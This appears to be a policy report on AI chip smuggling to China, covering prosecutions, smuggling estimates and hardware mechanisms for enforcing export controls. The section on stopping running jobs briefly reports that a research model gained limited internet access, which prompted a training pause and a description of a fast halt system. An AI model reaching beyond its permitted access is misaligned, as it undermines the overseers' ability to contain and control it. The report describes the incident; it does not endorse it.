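The case of Hao Global, a company near Houston, went through these steps unusually fast. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, bought Nvidia chips from an American supplier and lied about them on shipping documents. The company had almost no assets, but investigators traced more than $50 million it had received to China. The scheme began in October 2024, police arrested Hsu in May 2025, and he had pleaded guilty by November 2025. The prosecutor called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling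 $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

### The Super Micro prosecution

A much larger case concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. The buyer claimed to be the final user but allegedly sent many of the servers on to China in unmarked boxes. The indictment's only firm figure for servers sent to China is at least $510 million worth, over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

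The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for an audit by Super Micro's own compliance staff in August 2025, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the second visit, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies. This could fool an inspector who only counts servers and reads their labels, which is one reason for the interest in electronic location checks.

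The footage and the defendants' encrypted messages are evidence about what each person knew. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, while Chang remained a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not prove Liaw's part in it or the $2.5 billion total.

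Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, and the company denies knowing about the scheme, but it did profit from the sales. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the alleged front company provided one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. A compliance department has to be very independent to question a customer of that size.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to press findings quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 might be in China, but they might also be in storage or at sites Nvidia did not count. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

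The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement from the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation.

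Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025. It does not enforce other countries' export controls, so police investigated whether anyone had broken Singaporean law by making false declarations about where the servers were going. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police needed foreign records to find out whether they had gone further. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, complains that Super Micro, one of the suppliers the government asked for information, cooperated only to a limited extent, and that American authorities gave little help despite repeated requests. Super Micro says it was responsive. In February 2026 police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations. They issued her a warning for giving them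 inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

Searches elsewhere were also inconclusive. Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request and found empty server racks but no chips, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, according to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware).

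Stronger physical evidence of diversion through Malaysia emerged on 30 November. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte used a serial number to confirm that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Financing documents link the rack to a Shanghai site associated with Alice Huang. But Gigabyte did not name its customer, and Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025. The rack therefore shows that restricted chips reached China through Malaysia, but not that Megaspeed sent them.

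The United States added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit in Singapore and 13 months after Senator Cotton's office (2025) sent the Commerce Department a letter of concern about the company. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the listing came about two weeks after news of a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. No government has charged Megaspeed, and the United States can blacklist a company on a judgement about risk without finding it guilty. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* quotes the official American position that there is a "significant risk" of the company being or becoming involved in diversion.

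Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the listing has almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because it lacks a clause extending it to goods made abroad. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that other rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made, and that Megaspeed's licence applications now face a presumption of denial. If so, the listing does block advanced chips, though Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed long before.

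### How many chips reach China

Confirmed shipments give only a very low minimum for the number of chips smuggled. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in trade data 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, which would buy perhaps 500 chips at $25,000 each. C4ADS (2026) also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It counted only chips that the documents named, so relabelled chips would not appear.

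Researchers have to extrapolate to estimate the rest. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled to China in 2024. They considered two kinds of smuggling. In one, small shell companies buy from resellers. In the other, cloud companies that serve as fronts buy in bulk from server makers and send part of each order to China. They used reported cases to set plausible ranges for the number of smugglers and the size of their orders, then had a computer draw values from those ranges many times. The median result was 140,000 chips, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock listed in the advertisements implied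 about 100,000 H100s, though sellers may exaggerate.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China through the end of 2025 in two ways. The first starts with alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each sells, then adds chips that buyers import without going through those sellers.

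| Estimate through 2025 | Middle value, H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

A simplified version of the first method shows why the range is so wide. Super Micro's servers account for about 141,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed's missing chips account for 111,000. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and 30,000 from smaller cases add up to about 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that roughly 80 percent of what it has read is accurate, which leaves about 150,000. The true total is then about 600,000 if a quarter of all smuggling becomes public, 1.5 million if a tenth does, and under 200,000 if four-fifths does. Epoch AI based its middle value of about a quarter partly on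 research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

The resale method has a similar problem. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. The two methods are also less independent than they seem, because several cases count as evidence for both and the resale model is partly based on the one by Grunewald and Fist. The combined interval is therefore probably too narrow. The known total also depends heavily on Megaspeed. If its missing chips were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the alleged diversions would shrink by almost 40 percent.

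### What smuggling adds to China's total

Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents for Chinese owners leaves out smuggled chips. Adding the middle estimate of smuggled chips would bring China's total to about 1.78 million at the end of 2025, with a little over a third of them smuggled. Smuggled chips would make up about 21 percent of the total at the bottom of the range and 59 percent at the top. China's share of the world's AI compute would rise from just over 5 percent to about 9 percent with the middle estimate, or 13 percent at the top of the range. The world total would stay the same, because Nvidia's sales figures already include these chips. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

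### The resources of the export bureau

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026. Enforcement received about $55 million a year, which had to cover all controlled goods, including those going to Russia. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The servers in the Super Micro case cost 13 times as much as BIS's 2025 budget.

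More money would probably help BIS. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252.5 million to settle allegations that it had sent equipment from South Korea to a restricted Chinese company without a licence, according to Mondaq. The penalty was larger than BIS's 2025 budget. Grunewald and Fist also want Congress to reward whistleblowers, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. Insiders can often provide evidence of who knew where the goods were going, which trade records lack.

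But some delays are political decisions rather than the result of a staff shortage, and a larger budget would not necessarily change them. Before November 2026, the Commerce Department had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025. According to The Korea Times, it had also held off listing DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT.

The US government eventually brought several cases. The Department of Justice counts 17 defendants in six investigations into chip smuggling under the Trump administration. Singapore has brought 41 charges against one executive over purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of these cases are still only allegations.

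### Cutting off a cloud customer

A cloud company can switch off a customer's access within minutes because it keeps the chips. A chip seller can refuse further orders but has no control over chips it has already delivered.

Microsoft did something like this in September 2025. The *Guardian* and two partner outlets had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Its president, Brad Smith, said reviewers relied on the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not look at the customer's content. Those records showed that Israel's defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account. Microsoft then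 disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services but continued its other work for Israel.

The records were enough to confirm a specific allegation, but Microsoft had not noticed the problem itself. An earlier review published in May had found no evidence of a breach. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon instead. Losing one provider may therefore only delay a determined customer, unless other providers refuse it as well.

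Landlords can have a similar effect. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit rented 18 megawatts from DayOne, enough power for about 12,000 H100s. The day after the blacklisting, DayOne began telling its lenders that it would end the contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. DayOne had its own reason to act quickly, because its plans to sell shares in the United States depended on removing every link to Megaspeed. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed in February, long before the blacklisting.

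### Who should decide

A provider is often a poor judge of its own customers. It loses revenue if it cuts off a large customer, so it may accept a weak explanation. It may also be too strict with a competitor or a customer that the government dislikes. xAI, for example, could benefit from an interruption to Anthropic's work at Colossus 1. Officials do not have these commercial interests, but they have political ones and know less about what is running on the machines.

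A reasonable compromise would let a provider suspend a customer for a few days if it gives written reasons, and require a regulator's approval for anything longer. The regulator should also be able to order a suspension even if the provider objects. The customer could then challenge the regulator's decision in court.

Customers have much weaker protection today. A cloud customer can sue for breach of contract, but a start-up may fail long before the case ends. A supplier can also stop selling without official notice, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out in discussing Nvidia's "no sell" list. Companies on the Entity List can ask for removal, but one department's vote can block it.

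The harm from a mistake depends on what the customer is running. A training run can usually resume from its last checkpoint, so the main loss is time. If 20,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, a mistaken one-day halt costs about $1 million. Stopping a service that hospitals or banks use could do harm that a refund would not repair, so a customer who serves the public should get time to move, except in an emergency. DayOne is giving Megaspeed's unit up to 90 days.

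### Stopping a running job

An emergency may require a much faster response. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

This is an internal safety system, and OpenAI decides when to use it. It makes it harder for developers to argue that a fast halt is technically impossible, but it gives regulators no way to order one. The 35 seconds also cover only the time after someone has noticed the problem and decided to act. If deciding takes two weeks, a slightly faster halt makes little difference. A halt at one company also can't stop copies of a model that someone else has stolen and is running elsewhere.

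A regulator could require large developers to maintain such a system, test it regularly, and name someone who can use it at any hour. It would also have to prevent false orders, because an attacker could use them to shut down a competitor.

### Whether slow punishment deters

Smugglers in the best-known cases had plenty of time before anyone stopped them.

| Case | Start of the alleged conduct | First charge, arrest or official penalty | Result by early December 2026 |
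|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | October 2024 | Arrest in May 2025 | Guilty plea |
| Super Micro servers | October 2023 | Charges in March 2026 | One guilty plea, one denial, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | Not established; under investigation since 2024 | Blacklisting in November 2026 | No charges |
| Applied Materials | November 2020 | Settlement in February 2026 | $252.5 million |

Fines can still deter people if they are large enough. If a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and sells them in China for $150 million, the profit is $50 million, ignoring other costs. The maximum civil fine is about $200 million, so smuggling loses money on average once the chance of a maximum fine exceeds one in four. But Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be twice the manufacturer's price. The profit would then be $100 million, and the chance of a maximum fine would have to exceed one in two to make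 smuggling unprofitable. If only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and only some of that leads to a fine, fines alone are probably too weak. A shell company such as Hao Global also has almost no money to pay a fine.

Prison is a stronger threat, but only to people the authorities can arrest. Chang is a fugitive, and none of the six people Singapore is investigating in the Megaspeed case has been in the country since the investigation began. Buyers in China have even less to fear, because Chinese law does not forbid reselling chips subject to American export controls.

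The threat of punishment should work best on established companies that depend on American chips, banks and investors, but it does not always deter them. Super Micro had broken export rules before, in a case involving Iran (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*), and that experience did not prevent its co-founder's alleged scheme. Still, investigators who catch a repeat smuggler often learn about earlier deals, so even a late arrest can expose a whole network. Epoch AI thinks the recent cases may have reduced smuggling, but no figures yet confirm this.

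### Harms that cannot wait for a trial

Punishment suits violations that each do limited damage and that the offender is likely to repeat. A company that files an incident report late can pay a fine and file the next one on time. Chip smuggling partly fits, since stopping a smuggler prevents further shipments, but the chips already in China stay there.

Smuggled chips can be used to train a model before a case reaches court, and a conviction would not delete that model. By Epoch AI's conversion, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in April and May 2025 would equal about 29,000 H100s. Running at 35 percent of peak speed for the ten months until prosecutors announced charges, they could have performed 2.6 × 10^26 operations, more than twice the American threshold for frontier models.

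Deterrence is weaker still against a developer who believes a dangerous model is safe. Such a developer does not expect a disaster, so a heavy penalty for causing one does little to change its decisions. A penalty for skipping a required test or misreporting a training run is more useful, because the developer knows it is breaking the rule and the regulator can act before anyone is hurt. Sun's plea to obstructing justice and Singapore's charges over false statements about servers follow the same principle. Prosecutors can often prove that someone lied to an inspector or a supplier long before they can prove where every chip went.

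## Building limits into the chips

Police and courts act after a violation, when a smuggled chip may already have been in use for months. A limit built into the chip could take effect before any harm occurred, even in a data centre in Shenzhen, where American investigators have no access.

Policy researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for features built into chips to help enforce rules on their use. Some only report where a chip is or what software it runs, while others can slow the chip down or stop it.

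| Mechanism | What it would do | What it needs | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Show that a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | A secret key in the chip, a software update, trusted servers | Demonstrated on H100s; Nvidia offers similar software |
| Expiring licence | Slow or stop a chip that has no current permit | A tamper-resistant counter and permit check in the chip | Research |
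| Networking limit | Keep chips from joining a large cluster | Chips that identify each other before linking at full speed | Research |
| Approval by several parties | Keep a large job from starting until all have signed | Licences or networking limits, and agreement on who signs | On paper |

### How a chip identifies itself

All four mechanisms rely on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity or the software it runs. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret number, called a private key, which the chip uses to sign messages and which should never leave the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. Each request for a statement includes a new random number that the chip must sign, so nobody can reuse an old reply.

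Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Many chips run only firmware signed by the manufacturer. A manufacturer can therefore add some mechanisms to chips it has already sold, if the owners install the update. Nvidia's H100 already supports attestation because customers who rent chips want proof that the hardware is genuine.

A signature is much harder to fake than a label. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried real serial-number stickers, but they could not have signed a reply.

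### Location checks

Satellite navigation is little use for finding a chip, because its signals are too weak to reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method based on delay instead:

1. A "landmark server" in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
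3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Light in a glass fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. A regulator who suspects the owner has a faster connection, such as a radio link, should use the 1,500 km limit.

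Winding cables, busy routers and signing the reply all add delay, which can only make a chip look farther away than it is. For example, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be on the Chinese mainland or the island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds, and signing alone may take longer than that.

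A smuggled chip would probably not reply to a location check, but neither would a broken or switched-off one. The checks would therefore give investigators a list of chips to ask about, and someone would still have to visit the sites.

The method looks cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the method would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, no more than the price of 500 H100s. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google's cloud, which suggests that a regulator might not need to build its own.

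### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has built similar software, which estimates which country a chip is in from network delays and uses the chip's existing security features, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia at first described it as a way for data centres to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. A spokesperson called it a "customer-installed software agent" in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, when the company had not yet confirmed that the software could locate chips.

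On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is less than 2 percent of the 7 million chips that Nvidia said it had shipped by late 2025.

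Optional software does little against smugglers, who would not install it. Requiring it is more useful, because a customer whose chips stop reporting has to explain why. But the company that sells the chips still decides which customers must install it.

The announcement also weakens the argument that tracking is impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

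### The Chip Security Act

The act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that sellers export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The most recent public text is the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June. It accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
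- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the department trusts, that all its chips are accounted for;
- timed location checks with a landmark server;
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and user, which would amount to a chip registry for exports. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

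If the president signs the act at the end of December 2026, the department must report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and have final rules in force by the end of the year. It must also study stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and may require them within another two years. It may waive any requirement that places an undue burden on American competitiveness if it meets other conditions and gives Congress 30 days' notice.

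Earlier versions were stricter. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended this to a year. The original also required the department to study ways to verify workloads and to alter illegally acquired chips, but the June 2026 text mentions neither.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes two sensible criticisms of the version that a House committee passed in March. "Periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, although they are upper limits and the department could act sooner.

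The act is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By July it was in the package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to Senator Jim Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December it was included in the final defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts. Eastland reports that negotiators made minimal changes to the three bills and expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it.

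### Expiring licences

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. An expiring licence would make a stolen or smuggled chip lose most of its value. The owner would regularly receive a new licence for each chip, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. The chip would check the signature, count its own operations and slow down or stop once it reached the number the licence allowed. The chip would not need an internet connection, because the owner could load the licence from a file.

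Suppose a permit allows one H100 to do 9 × 10^20 operations. At 35 percent of peak speed, it would last about a month:

9 × 10^20 ÷ (990 trillion × 0.35) ≈ 2.6 million seconds

A chip running at full speed would use up the permit in ten and a half days. An operation count is easier to secure than an expiry date, because a chip may not keep accurate time while it is switched off.

A large cluster can do a lot of computing with even a month's allowance. If someone diverted 20,000 H100s just after their permits were issued, the chips could together do 1.8 × 10^25 operations before they stopped, which is more than the EU's threshold. A regulator might therefore want to issue weekly permits for large clusters, but a short delay in issuing one could then interrupt a legitimate customer's work.

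Some of the parts needed to build limits into chips already exist. Ansari notes that H100s have counters for operations and network traffic, but these are meant for finding faults, and an owner may be able to interfere with them through the firmware. Intel has also sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a signed licence, though the processors still worked without one.

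James Petrie, a compute security researcher, has designed a stronger version in which thousands of small blocks spread across the chip each check the permit and control part of the chip's essential circuitry. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Defeating one block would not switch off the limit, but no single protective case would surround them all.

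Foster once planned a bill that would also stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act contains no such requirement.

### Networking limits

Disabling a chip altogether also stops harmless work. A networking limit would let customers use chips in small groups but not combine them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined this idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set".

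Before delivery, the manufacturer would store on each chip a signed list of the chips in its group. When two chips connected, each would verify the other's identity. If both were on the list, they would exchange data at full speed. Otherwise the connection would be slow or would not open at all.

A group of 256 H100s running at 35 percent of peak speed would need about 3.5 years to reach 10^25 FLOP and 36 years to reach 10^26. But it could still run a large model for thousands of users. The United States could then allow exports to a hospital network or an online shop with less fear that the buyer would build a frontier cluster.

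Making every link somewhat slower would achieve much less. The H800's links were less than half as fast as the H100's, but DeepSeek's engineers redesigned their software to keep the chips busy while data was moving. A networking limit would need a far larger difference than that between link speeds inside and outside the group of chips, and even that might not be enough.

### Training over slow links

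In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, a method that needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for tens or hundreds of steps. The sites then exchange only the overall changes to the weights, average them and continue from the result.

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run used up to 112 H100s on three continents, which exchanged updates every 100 steps. The chips spent 83 percent of their time computing when the sites were spread around the world, and 96 percent when all were in the United States. Training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in total.

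Covenant-72B, from early 2026, was the largest run of this kind at the time. Participants connected over the ordinary internet trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and their chips were computing about 94 percent of the time. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok-3. Compute for the largest such runs had grown about eightfold in 16 months. At that rate, a run of this kind would reach 10^26 FLOP around the middle of 2029.

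Even with high utilisation, distributed training across many sites may need more computing to produce an equally good model, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. But a government or large company with identical chips and private lines could do better than volunteers, who may join or leave at any time.

A limit on group size would also have to be small to stop each group from holding its own copy of a model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Eight H100s could therefore hold a model of 40 billion parameters, and a group of 256 could hold one of more than a trillion.

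The groups also would not need especially fast connections. If each sent one byte per parameter every eight hours, it would need about 0.3 gigabits per second for a trillion-parameter model, which a good office internet connection can carry. A regulator could set a lower limit on traffic leaving the group and still let it answer questions in text. But at 2 megabytes per second, loading a new trillion-byte model would take almost six days, and customers who work with video would have little use for such a group.

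Networking limits would therefore make secret training slower and harder, but they would be a poor basis for a ban that has to last many years.

### Approval by several parties

Some very large training runs may be acceptable if the right people have examined them first. American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s, so the people who physically hold a weapon cannot arm it on their own. A similar lock on a cluster would prevent one person or organisation from starting a very large training run alone.

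Suppose a company has 20,000 chips in 80 groups of 250, and the groups normally cannot link at full speed. To train a larger model, the company writes a plan that states the number of chips, the maximum number of operations and the safety tests it will run. The plan becomes a permit once the company, a regulator and an independent evaluator have all signed it. The chips check the three signatures, link up for this job and separate again when the permit expires.

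The cryptography is routine, since banks and software companies already protect important keys by requiring several people to sign. Applying it to a training run is harder. Unlike a weapon, which is one object, a large job consists of many small tasks on thousands of chips, and no single chip can measure the size of the whole job. Approval would therefore depend on reliable networking limits or on counting operations across the cluster. The chips would also need to attest to the software they run. Otherwise, the company could sign one plan and run another.

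Requiring everyone's signature would protect against a thief, a reckless executive or a hacked regulator, but it would give each party a veto. If two signatures out of three were enough, no single party could block a run, but two could approve a dangerous one. The choice depends on whether a mistaken refusal or a mistaken approval would do more harm.

### A separate processor to enforce the rules

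Limits fixed in silicon could soon be out of date. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues propose adding a second, "guarantee" processor to each AI chip and enclosing both in a tamper-resistant case. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check licences, count operations across a training run without counting any twice, or confirm that a developer had run an agreed test, all without revealing the model.

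The designs would be public so that buyers could look for hidden functions. Signed updates could change the rules after sale, so a government could start with reporting requirements and later add a limit on training without replacing the chips. This flexibility is the design's main advantage, but it also makes control of the updates extremely valuable. An agency that could add a safety rule could also add one that favoured its own country's companies, unless updates needed approval from several parties.

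Ansari considers one enclosed processor easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. Passing all traffic through it could also slow the chip, and no published work has measured by how much. Ansari suggests adapting existing counters for cooperative companies in the near term and developing guarantee processors for cases that need stronger security.

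### Readiness and the time it would take

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI hardware or enforcing rules on it. The four possible ratings are currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Ansari rates cloud billing records as currently deployable, customer checks as near-term, and secure counting of operations inside the chip as requiring research and development, which means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The review also places enforcement through hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

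Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If a company began in December 2026, the features would become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Location checks are much further along because they can use keys and firmware that already exist.

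### The kill-switch objection

Engineers worry that a feature for disabling chips would be a security hole. An attacker who stole the key for signing licences could sell fake ones, and an attacker who corrupted the counters or blocked new licences could shut down data centres around the world. A mistake could also shut them down. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan against such features, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

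The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s. Clipper gave the government a way to decrypt users' calls. Only one commercial phone included it, and political support collapsed because of the security risk.

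Supporters reply that the Chip Security Act does not require anything of the kind. A location check uses a signature that the chip can already produce, and it gives the server no power to read data or stop work. The comparison with Clipper is therefore weak for location checks. But the act does not forbid kill switches, contrary to CAIS Action Fund's claim. It says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require them. It does not stop a manufacturer from adding one or limit the department's other powers.

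The objection is much stronger for expiring licences, because their purpose is to disable the chip. Designers could reduce the danger by making an unlicensed chip slow down instead of stopping, allowing a grace period, and dividing control of the signing key. Buyers accept remote locking on smartphones, where California has required it since 2015 to protect against theft, but the phone's owner controls that lock. A bank may be less willing to accept a lock controlled by a foreign government.

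### Whether foreign buyers would trust the chips

China has already used this fear against Nvidia. In July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned the company over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. The quoted statement gave no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. Chinese state media also attacked the Chip Security Act. CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025) says location trackers had reportedly already turned up in some American exports.

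If the act erodes buyers' trust in American chips, the loss matters less in China than in countries such as Brazil, Malaysia and the Gulf states, which could in principle turn to Huawei. Beijing is replacing American chips for its own reasons, and US rules already forbid selling China the best ones. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to supply many of the other countries, so buyers there may dislike being tracked but have few alternatives.

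They might also get easier access to chips in return, because the act tells the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A Malaysian data centre that can prove where its chips are could then receive a licence more easily than one that cannot. If the department offers tracking without easier access, foreign governments will have good reason to look for another supplier as soon as one exists.

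### Whether owners could tamper

An owner has physical control of the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that location methods are easy to fool and untested at scale. That criticism is fair for methods that rely on what a device reports about itself. A timed, signed reply is harder to fake, but the check would fail if the owner extracted the chip's key or found a flaw in its firmware.

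The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are weaker than protection built into the hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument is convincing if faking each chip's location requires separate physical work. But if the same software flaw can be exploited on every chip of a given model, faking 10,000 locations may take little more work than faking one.

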